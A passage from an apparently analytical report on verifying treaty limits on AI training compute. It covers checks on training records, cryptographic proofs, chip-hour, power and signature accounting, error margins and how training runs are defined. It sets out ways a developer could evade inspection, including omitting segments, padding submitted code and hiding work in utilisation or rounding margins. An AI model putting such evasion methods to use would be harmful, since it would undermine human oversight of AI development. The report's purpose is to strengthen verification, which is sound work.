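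A developer that wanted to declare 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion could leave out half the segments. The record would start from a model that was already partly trained, or it would contain a jump where the missing segments had been. A random sample of 114 segments would have less than a 2% chance of including a single jump among 6,000 segments. Inspectors therefore also need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as checking that the parameters never change by an abnormally large amount.

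Two other measures make records harder to fabricate. Inspectors can require the initial parameters and the order of the data to come from a verifiably random source, which prevents the developer from choosing them to suit a false record. They can also test each checkpoint on the data the developer says was used just before it was saved. A model usually predicts text better just after training on it, so the checkpoint should do unusually well on that data.

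Choi and colleagues found experimental support for these tests. In some of their experiments, random differences between machines were small compared with the signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues call the defences powerful, but note that testing has been limited and that new attacks remain possible. Nobody has proved that passing all the tests rules out a false record.

The developer could also rig the training code, for example by making it load finished parameters hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring separate functions for the prediction, the correction and the parameter update. Inspectors could run each function in isolation and replace the developer's calculation of the corrections with their own.

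### Hardware randomness and reinforcement learning

Two honest runs of the same program can end with slightly different parameters because of rounding. If a chip keeps four significant digits, adding 0.0004 to 1.000 twice leaves 1.000, because each addition rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and the total rounds to 1.001. Chips divide long sums among many circuits and may add the numbers in a different order each time.

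Developers can fix the order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. At 8.2%, the reference run would take about 765,000 chip-hours instead of 707,000. The slowdown could be much larger when a developer splits each layer of a large model across several chips, because with current software, making those chips' exchanges repeatable reduces their data rate by 64 to 89%. Still, exact repetition seems possible on a large scale, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on what it called fully deterministic infrastructure.

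Inspectors could instead tolerate small differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which a committee reruns parts of the training on its own devices and keeps everything except the hardware the same. Any difference an honest developer can't avoid then comes from the hardware, and the inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data during the run. Nobody can put those data in a random order beforehand, so inspectors lose one of their main defences against fabricated records. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer's method of generating data wouldn't help a known attack, but they don't describe a tested way to do this.

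Inspectors also have to reproduce the model's answers, in which one different token can change everything that follows. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible here. The developer would record the random numbers used to choose tokens, and inspectors would rerun whole batches of prompts, because in some sparse models one prompt can affect the answer to another. Whole-number arithmetic would remove most of the rounding problem. If inspectors could check only pre-training, they would have to rely on the developer's account of the rest of the training, which made up about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's operations by the earlier estimate.

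### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it had followed a declared procedure without revealing its model or data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that prevents it from later changing the secret data but doesn't reveal them. It then produces a short mathematical proof that a certain computation on those data gave a certain result. Inspectors can check the proof without repeating the computation.

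To support a compute limit, such a proof must cover the training steps themselves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate that a model with committed parameters reaches a stated score on public text. The trainer can't substitute other parameters or claim a better score, but the certificate doesn't show how many operations the training took. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proving training as much harder than proving a single answer from a model, because training is long, often involves randomness and builds each step on the previous ones.

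Producing these proofs takes far longer than checking them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one small fine-tuning step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the settings. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take 47 hours to prove, but an inspector with a laptop could check the combined proof in about an eighth of a second. The method trains only a small set of added parameters, which makes the proofs roughly ten times smaller than they would be for ordinary training.

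Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a full training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. By that estimate, proving the reference run would take 3.5 × 10^11 H100-hours. That would take all of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips two years, even if each were as fast as an H100.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid most of this overhead by proving only random samples. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results during training, while a device the inspectors trust records hashes of the data passing between servers. The inspectors later choose entries at random from the results of a large multiplication, and the developer proves that those entries are correct. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them is about 10^−20.

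The design could also enforce a limit in FLOP. Each step's proof would add that step's operations to a running total, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total passed the declared maximum. Inspectors would learn that the run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP. They would also learn the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not its full design.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. They haven't built the system, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. DeepSeek-R1 would fall outside it because it uses the first two. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a network with even a million parameters. They apparently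 mean in the arithmetic that AI chips use, since they cite earlier proofs for larger networks in simplified arithmetic. If proving the backward pass turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

### Accounting for the rest of a site's work

Even a perfect proof covers only the run the developer declared. To find out whether the site did anything else, inspectors need compute accounting. Baker and colleagues describe three methods, all of which compare the site's total computing with the amount covered by confirmed declarations.

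| Method | Total that inspectors measure | Part that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: efficient use | Chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU) |
| B: power | Operations performed, estimated from power readings | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
| C: physical signatures | Chip-hours | Chip-hours with the physical signature of a confirmed workload |

The declared operations in this table exclude repeated ones, and inspectors must already have confirmed them, for example by rerunning samples.

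Inspectors have to account for everything the chips did, whichever of the three methods they use. For a chatbot, they could rerun a random sample of users' prompts, so the company would have to keep the prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would cost only about 0.01% as much as processing them. But the prompts might contain medical records or government secrets. To limit exposure of this information, the company could keep the prompts for only a few days, or large customers could store their own. For a climate simulation, inspectors could rerun the calculation between two saved states, much as they would for training.

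### Chip-hours at an assumed efficiency

An H100 running at full speed performs 3.56 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour. If inspectors assume an MFU of 50%, method A gives

1.0 × 10^24 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 566,000 chip-hours

for the reference run. The run really took 707,000 hours, because the developer achieved only 40%. A fifth of the hours therefore look unexplained, although the chips did nothing else.

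| MFU that inspectors assume | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 707,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 566,000 | 141,000 |
| 60% | 471,000 | 236,000 |

Inspectors still have good reason to assume a high MFU. If they assumed 40%, a developer that reached 50% would have 141,000 hours to spare for undeclared work.

Inspectors also have to use the peak speed for the number format used in training, and they could identify that format by rerunning a segment of the training run. A manufacturer might misstate a chip's speed, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or removing its layers and scanning the circuits.

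### Why the power method conflicts with it

Method B allows for a developer's inefficiency, because a chip that spends half its time waiting performs fewer operations. However, it can make repeated work look like undeclared work. In the most cautious version, inspectors assume that HFU equals MFU, so the reference run accounts for 1.0 × 10^24 operations. If the chips repeat every forward pass to save memory, they perform 1.3 × 10^24 operations, and about a quarter of those look undeclared.

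For training, this assumption conflicts with the one in method A. Method A assumes that the developer uses whatever techniques give the highest MFU, which can include repeating calculations, while the cautious version of method B assumes that it repeats nothing. A developer that repeats calculations to reach the assumed MFU would therefore seem to have performed undeclared operations, while one that avoids repeats might miss that MFU and seem to have used undeclared hours. This conflict can arise in practice, as Google's PaLM run performed 25% more operations than the model needed. Inference normally involves no repeated operations, so the two methods are compatible there.

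Inspectors using method B also have to convert power into operations. It would help to rerun the declared work on their own chips and measure its energy use. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2 to 3%. They calculate that with chips matched about that closely, rerunning would reduce the maximum computing that could be hidden from an A100's power meter from 116% of the chip's capacity to 34%.

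That improvement depends on knowing the monitored chip's clock speed, since a developer could run the declared work at a more energy-efficient clock speed than the inspectors used. Without this information, the figure stays at about 100%. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues leave this for later research.

### Matching physical signatures

In Method C, inspectors record the pattern of power draw or data traffic that the declared work produces, then look for hours when a chip's activity doesn't match it. They can make the recordings on their own chips, or on the developer's chips under supervision.

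Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested supervised recording on one NVIDIA H200. The test used a small language model with 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of readings from a current probe. The detection software learned only from permitted activities: reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways.

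In continuous monitoring, the software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It needed no examples of training to learn from, unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's software and Rahman and Tajdari's.

The method depends on the quality of the original recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. But if the chip was secretly training while inspectors made the recordings, the software could miss later training without raising an alarm. Inspectors would need to control the recording session and then test the software with training they had started themselves.

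They would also need recordings from several days. Software trained on a few minutes of text generation from one day flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. The test doesn't show how well the method would work on a large cluster serving many models, each of which would need its own recordings.

An alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's software was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Inspectors could count the suspicious chip-hours, but they would need another method to find out how many training operations those hours contained. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might find a way to do a declared job in fewer hours while imitating its usual signature, and they leave possible defences to later research.

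### Access and secrets

The quantities that inspectors can measure most independently are also the ones that say least about a model.

| Quantity | Access that inspectors need | What they could learn | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | The building or each server | The site's size and activity; with very fast readings, details of models | Meters exist, but converting their readings into operations needs research |
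| Chip-hours | Servers and the chip register | The number, type and location of a country's chips | Visits are possible now; tamper-proof server enclosures still need development |
| Counter readings | The chips, their firmware and their keys | Total computing and how efficiently the owner uses it | Ordinary counters exist, but secure ones don't |
| Calculated operations | Code, training data and checkpoints | The model's design, data and parameters | Rerunning works in experiments, but its secure facilities and cryptographic proofs need development |

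A chip register could have military value, because it would show a rival where a country's AI capacity is. Checking calculated operations puts more at risk, because it involves the checkpoints, and anyone who copies those has the model. Baker and colleagues would keep this material in a small cluster under joint control. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, so that they could trust the results. The developer would control the outer room, block wireless signals and search people as they left. The cluster could report only whether the run complied.

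In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that partial rerunning would be ready in one to five years, but called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Inspectors could also check declarations by recording the traffic between servers. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single recorder would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to save random samples. They say that using those samples to work out what code the cluster ran is an unsolved problem. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* monitors only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It produces raw evidence, which inspectors would still have to use to check the declared work.

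A treaty could also restrict what the chips can do, which would reduce the need to inspect code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. These groups could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This restriction suits a high limit better than a low one, because 128 H100s could complete the reference run alone in about 230 days.

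Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous checks for deception. Ansari quotes the researchers who defined this level of audit as saying it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

In the meantime, the developer's staff could help check its declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of a declaration that concern their work, on a computer that both sides supervise. An engineer who had prepared 2.4 trillion tokens would notice if the developer had declared only 1.2 trillion. The inspectors wouldn't see the declaration, but they could use a hash to confirm that the employee had seen the official version. This method requires no new technology, but it fails if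 every employee who knows about a violation is willing to lie.

Experiments so far have tested single parts of such a system, and Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes as work still to be done. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require unverified chips to be shut down. Until better tools exist, that rule could stop honest companies whose work is hard to check.

### When an honest developer fails the check

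Meta's published figures show how far method A could mislead an inspector about an inefficient developer. Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million H100-hours, but at an assumed MFU of 50%, its operations would have needed only about 3.5 million. The remaining hours would be enough for almost five reference runs. An inspector who trusted the assumption would suspect a large hidden project, although nothing suggests that there was one.

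Besides assuming a realistic MFU or helping developers improve theirs, inspectors could time the developer's code. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may need to submit two versions, one that is easy to check and one that runs at the original speed. If the second version reached only 25% MFU on an identical trusted cluster, the code's inefficiency would be an innocent explanation for the missing hours.

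A dishonest developer could exploit this by submitting code with unnecessary calculations and running a faster version in its own data centre. Inspectors would have to search the code for such padding, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest form of exaggerated computing to counter. For method B, the parties could instead agree on a maximum ratio of HFU to MFU. A ratio of 1.33 would allow a developer to repeat every forward pass, but a developer that repeated none could use the same allowance for undeclared operations.

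Signature monitoring also produces false alarms. One every 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip, but at that rate a thousand chips would produce about 114 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at once. A detector for a whole site would produce fewer false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for a day of simulated readings, which would mean one false alarm every ten days across 100 honest sites.

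Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an investigation but don't by themselves establish a violation. Baker and colleagues would begin with a request for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If that didn't settle the matter, the inspectors could rerun more segments and interview more staff. In an extreme case, they could demand that the developer switch off its chips while they investigated.

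Repeated ambiguous results could still amount to a deliberate violation, so Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for them. An honest but inefficient developer might then have to accept a penalty or prove its innocence. The most direct proof would be to let inspectors read its code, which would expose the trade secrets that the other methods try to protect.

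## How much a declaration could leave out

A declaration can pass every available check and still leave out some computing, because each check has a margin of error. If a site could complete a thousand forbidden runs in a year, an unexplained 10% of its yearly computing is serious, because it is enough for a hundred of them. The same percentage is harmless at a site that couldn't complete even one forbidden run in a year.

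Part of the error is ordinary uncertainty, and part comes from numbers that the declarant supplies and inspectors can only roughly check.

### The numbers a declarant supplies

| Quantity | What the declarant supplies | Error that favours the declarant | What limits the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated operations | Tokens processed, activities counted, start and end of the run | Too low | Rerunning samples; the most the chips could have performed |
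| Chip-hours | Which hours were training, which chips were out of service | Too few training hours | The chip register and server meters |
| Chip-hours converted into operations | Utilisation | Too low | The best utilisation on similar clusters |
| Counter readings | Share of repeated operations, which model the work belonged to | Too many repeats | An agreed maximum ratio of HFU to MFU |
| Metered electricity | Overhead, energy per operation | Too high | Meters closer to the chips; tests on identical chips |

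Utilisation matters most, because a low figure helps a dishonest declarant by reducing the operations that inspectors calculate from a run's chip-hours and by making permitted work seem to fill more of the site's time. As a further check, Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring the pattern of power draw, which might change if the code were altered to raise utilisation above the inspectors' estimate.

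The owner also chooses how to describe the work. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers whose power readings each fit two explanations, one with 100 operations and one with 200. If the owner could pick the smaller figure for both, it would declare 200 operations in total when the servers might have performed 400. They propose rejecting combinations of explanations in which the owner would have gained by swapping the two servers' work.

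### The error budget of one site

If inspectors accept a false utilisation figure, the share of chip-hours left free for other work is

Free share = 1 − claimed utilisation ÷ actual utilisation

A site that claims 35% utilization but achieves 45% can finish its declared work in 78% of the declared time, leaving the other 22% of its chip-hours for undeclared work.

A site with 1,024 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation performs 1,024 × 990 trillion × 0.4 operations a second for 31.5 million seconds, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a tenth of that, 1.3 × 10^24, exceeds the limit of 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The next table applies four possible errors to this site, one at a time.

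| Number supplied | Claimed | Actual | Share unexplained | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% | 45% | 22% | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Operations performed per operation needed | 1.33 | 1.0 | 25% | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Cooling and losses in the building | 20% | 10% | 8% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Chips out of service | 2% | None | 2% | 2.6 × 10^23 |

Only the last error is too small to hide a forbidden run. To keep the unexplained part below 10^24, inspectors would have to know the site's utilisation to within about three percentage points. NVIDIA's counters and developers' own calculations differed by 0.3 to 4.1 points on large jobs, so even trustworthy counters wouldn't always be accurate enough.

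Electricity meters do worse. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that even with the strongest added checks, a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of what an A100 could do at full speed. If the same percentage held for H100s, the site could hide 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP a year. The uncertainty also grows with the amount of declared work, because inspectors don't know exactly how much energy each declared operation used.

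### The limit compared with the fleet

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP equals a year's work by 80 chips. That amount is the same however many chips the owner has, so inspectors must account for a larger share of chip use when the owner has more chips.

| H100s | Total in a year | Limit of 10^23 | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^26 |
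|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.8% | 8% | 78% | Out of reach |
| 16,384 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

Each percentage is the share of the year's computing that would be enough to reach that limit. With 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to know the utilisation to within 0.03 percentage points, which no method can do. Monthly accounts wouldn't help either, because small monthly discrepancies can add up to a whole training run over a year.

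The size of the limit relative to the fleet therefore matters more than the choice of unit. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, 8% of the work done by even a 100,000-chip fleet could go unexplained, and a rough measure might be good enough. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, subtracting declared work from the total can't show that a fleet of that size complied, whichever unit inspectors use. They would have to establish what each group of chips was doing, restrict the connections between groups, or have unverified chips switched off.

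Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee "thousands of AI chips for multiple months". Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft would therefore require finer accounting than Baker and colleagues aimed to provide.

Faster chips make the task even harder. Eight GB200s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if they trained entirely in FP4 at 40% utilisation.

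### Margins of 30% and 20%

The European Commission lets a company use any estimation method that is accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement". It allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training has finished. The company must document its assumptions and the uncertainty, and report the total to two significant figures.

Under these rules, a developer could report 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.3 × 10^24, which would matter a good deal under a ban. Rounding alone could hide a small violation. The reference run takes 1.008 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the limit, but rounds to 1.0 × 10^24, exactly the limit, at two significant figures.

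Erben and colleagues set their 20% cut-off for minor components by rounding up from the error of about 18% that typically remains after averaging the hardware-based and design-based estimates. They argue that smaller components fall within the measurement error, and that thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten. The developer would certify that the components it doesn't itemise come to less than 20% of the total, although the regulator could ask it to count a particular technique.

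If a developer left those components out of its total, the true figure could be 1.25 times the declared one. Under a treaty that copied both European margins, a developer could declare 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.6 × 10^24.

The cut-off would also conflict with separate limits on small stages of training. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1% of the total, so the developer wouldn't have to itemise it, yet it is three and a half times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training.

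Both margins are reasonable for the AI Act, which imposes duties rather than a ban and lets the Commission demand documents and impose fines. A rival state has more to gain from understating its training compute, and it could treat a 30% margin as permission to use 30% more. No higher authority can compel it to open its records.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for accounting standards that leave less room for "strategic gaming" and work the same way across companies and jurisdictions. Both matter even more in a treaty than in a domestic law. Casper, Bailey and Schreier also want to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, but a tight limit could discourage them if safety training counted toward it. Exempting safety training would give declarants another label they could use to leave compute out, and Erben and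 colleagues advise against an exemption because safety techniques can also make a model more capable.

One solution is to require the top of a developer's estimated range, instead of the middle, to stay below the limit. With a 30% margin, the developer could then plan for at most 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is a heavy burden on honest developers, but the wide margin is needed only before training. Afterwards, the developer knows how many tokens the model processed and can calculate the number of operations closely. The parties could accept a rough estimate in advance and require a final figure accurate to 5%, the margin the Frontier Model Forum recommends. A developer could then use about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP if it tracked the total and stopped in time.

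Neither European margin should apply to a whole site, because 30% of a year's computing on 100,000 H100s is enough for about 375 training runs of 10^24 FLOP. A 30% margin on a single run of that size could leave out only 30% of the computing needed for another.

### Where a run begins and ends

A developer can also lower a declared total by dividing the work into several runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its limits apply to each run, and its definitions and article on training contain no rule for when to add successive runs together.

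Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model three times, using 8 × 10^22 FLOP each time. The total is 2.4 × 10^23, well above the post-training limit of 10^23, but no single run exceeds it. Each run is above the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval, so inspectors would at least see all three and could refuse the later ones. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need approval, so inspectors might never learn of them.

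The boundaries of a run are also becoming less clear in ordinary practice. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers will update their models continuously, so compute will build up with no obvious start or finish. For such cases, they suggest that a company notify the authorities when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

Drafters have three main options:

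| Limit applies to | What inspectors add up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | Operations between a declared start and finish | Successive runs escape the total |
| Each model | All training behind the current parameters | Inspectors need the model's history, including work by earlier owners |
| Each site and year | Everything the chips did | The total includes inference and other permitted work |

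A limit per model best suits a treaty about capability, because a model keeps what it learned in earlier runs. The European Commission already takes this approach when one company does all the work on a model. It treats everything the company does to the model after pre-training starts as part of the same model, and expects the company to keep tracking cumulative training compute after release.

The EU uses a different rule when another company modifies the model. As the law firm Freshfields explains, that company becomes responsible as a provider if its changes use more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. If it can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

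This rule determines who has legal duties, but it would be a poor way to enforce a ban. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another. The final model would have had 1.9 times as much training compute as the original, but no company would have passed the one-third mark. A treaty would have to count the total across successive owners and assign a high figure to any model whose history is unknown.

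A limit per site and year avoids these questions, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would let a site run only 80 H100s at 40% utilisation, whatever they were used for. The limit would also need a rolling twelve-month period, because with calendar years a run that continued through New Year could use two years' allowances.

### The limit on post-training

The 10^23 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop developers from substantially improving existing models. For those models, the boundary between pre-training and post-training is clear, because the draft treats any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training. A developer therefore can't avoid the lower limit by calling the work pre-training.

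The boundary between pre-training and post-training is much less clear for new models. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on general text, then 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. The total is below the main limit of 10^24, but if the second stage counts as post-training, it uses twice the amount allowed. The draft counts reinforcement learning as pre-training if it comes before the model is adapted to a particular task or field, so the same computation could be legal or illegal depending on how the developer describes it.

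In the notes to the draft, the lower limit applies to models made before the agreement, but in the legal text it covers post-training in general. Adopting the notes' narrower reading would solve the problem. All training of a new model would count toward the 10^24 limit, and all further training of an old model, added up from the day the agreement took effect, would count toward the 10^23 limit.

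The lower limit would still be ten times harder to check by compute accounting. It equals eight H100s running for a year, or about 70,000 chip-hours. The 1,024-chip site could exceed it with less than 1% of its computing for the year.

### Adding up work across sites

Inspectors can add megawatt-hours from different sites directly, chip-hours after weighting them by chip type, and counter readings if they know the number formats. None of these totals requires anyone to say where a run began or which model it trained. A total of calculated operations does require that information, because inspectors must know which pieces of work belong together before they can add them.

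A total that ignores these boundaries gives only a ceiling on any single run. But *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies' role in regulation, notes that such a total is useful even when nobody knows what the jobs were. It can show that small users stayed under the limit. An owner with fewer than 32 H100s, for example, can't reach 10^24 FLOP in a year using 16-bit numbers, even at full speed. For a large owner, the ceiling is far above the limit, so it is little help in judging any one run. Kimpson and colleagues propose power monitoring that recognises training. This can help inspectors identify the training hours, but they would still have to decide which of those hours belonged to the same run.

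Tolerances have to apply to all of a declarant's sites combined. If inspectors ignored an unexplained 1% at ten sites, each with 1,024 H100s, the ignored work could total 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A declaration could also leave out entire sites. Electricity has an advantage here because the grid connects declared and undeclared sites alike. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how far accounting for a national grid's electricity could limit secret training. It suggests that combining grid data with meters inside declared data centres could tightly limit hidden computing at those centres, for example by showing that no power was going to a concealed area. It leaves that combination, and off-grid power, to later work.

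The limit is also too small to monitor through national electricity totals. The reference run would use about 570 to 760 megawatt-hours, less than one part in five million of the more than 4,000 terawatt-hours the United States uses each year. Monitors would therefore have to look at individual loads. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and notes that the size of a load doesn't show whether a site is used for AI. Ten megawatts would power about 9,300 H100s during training, enough to complete the reference run in just over three days.
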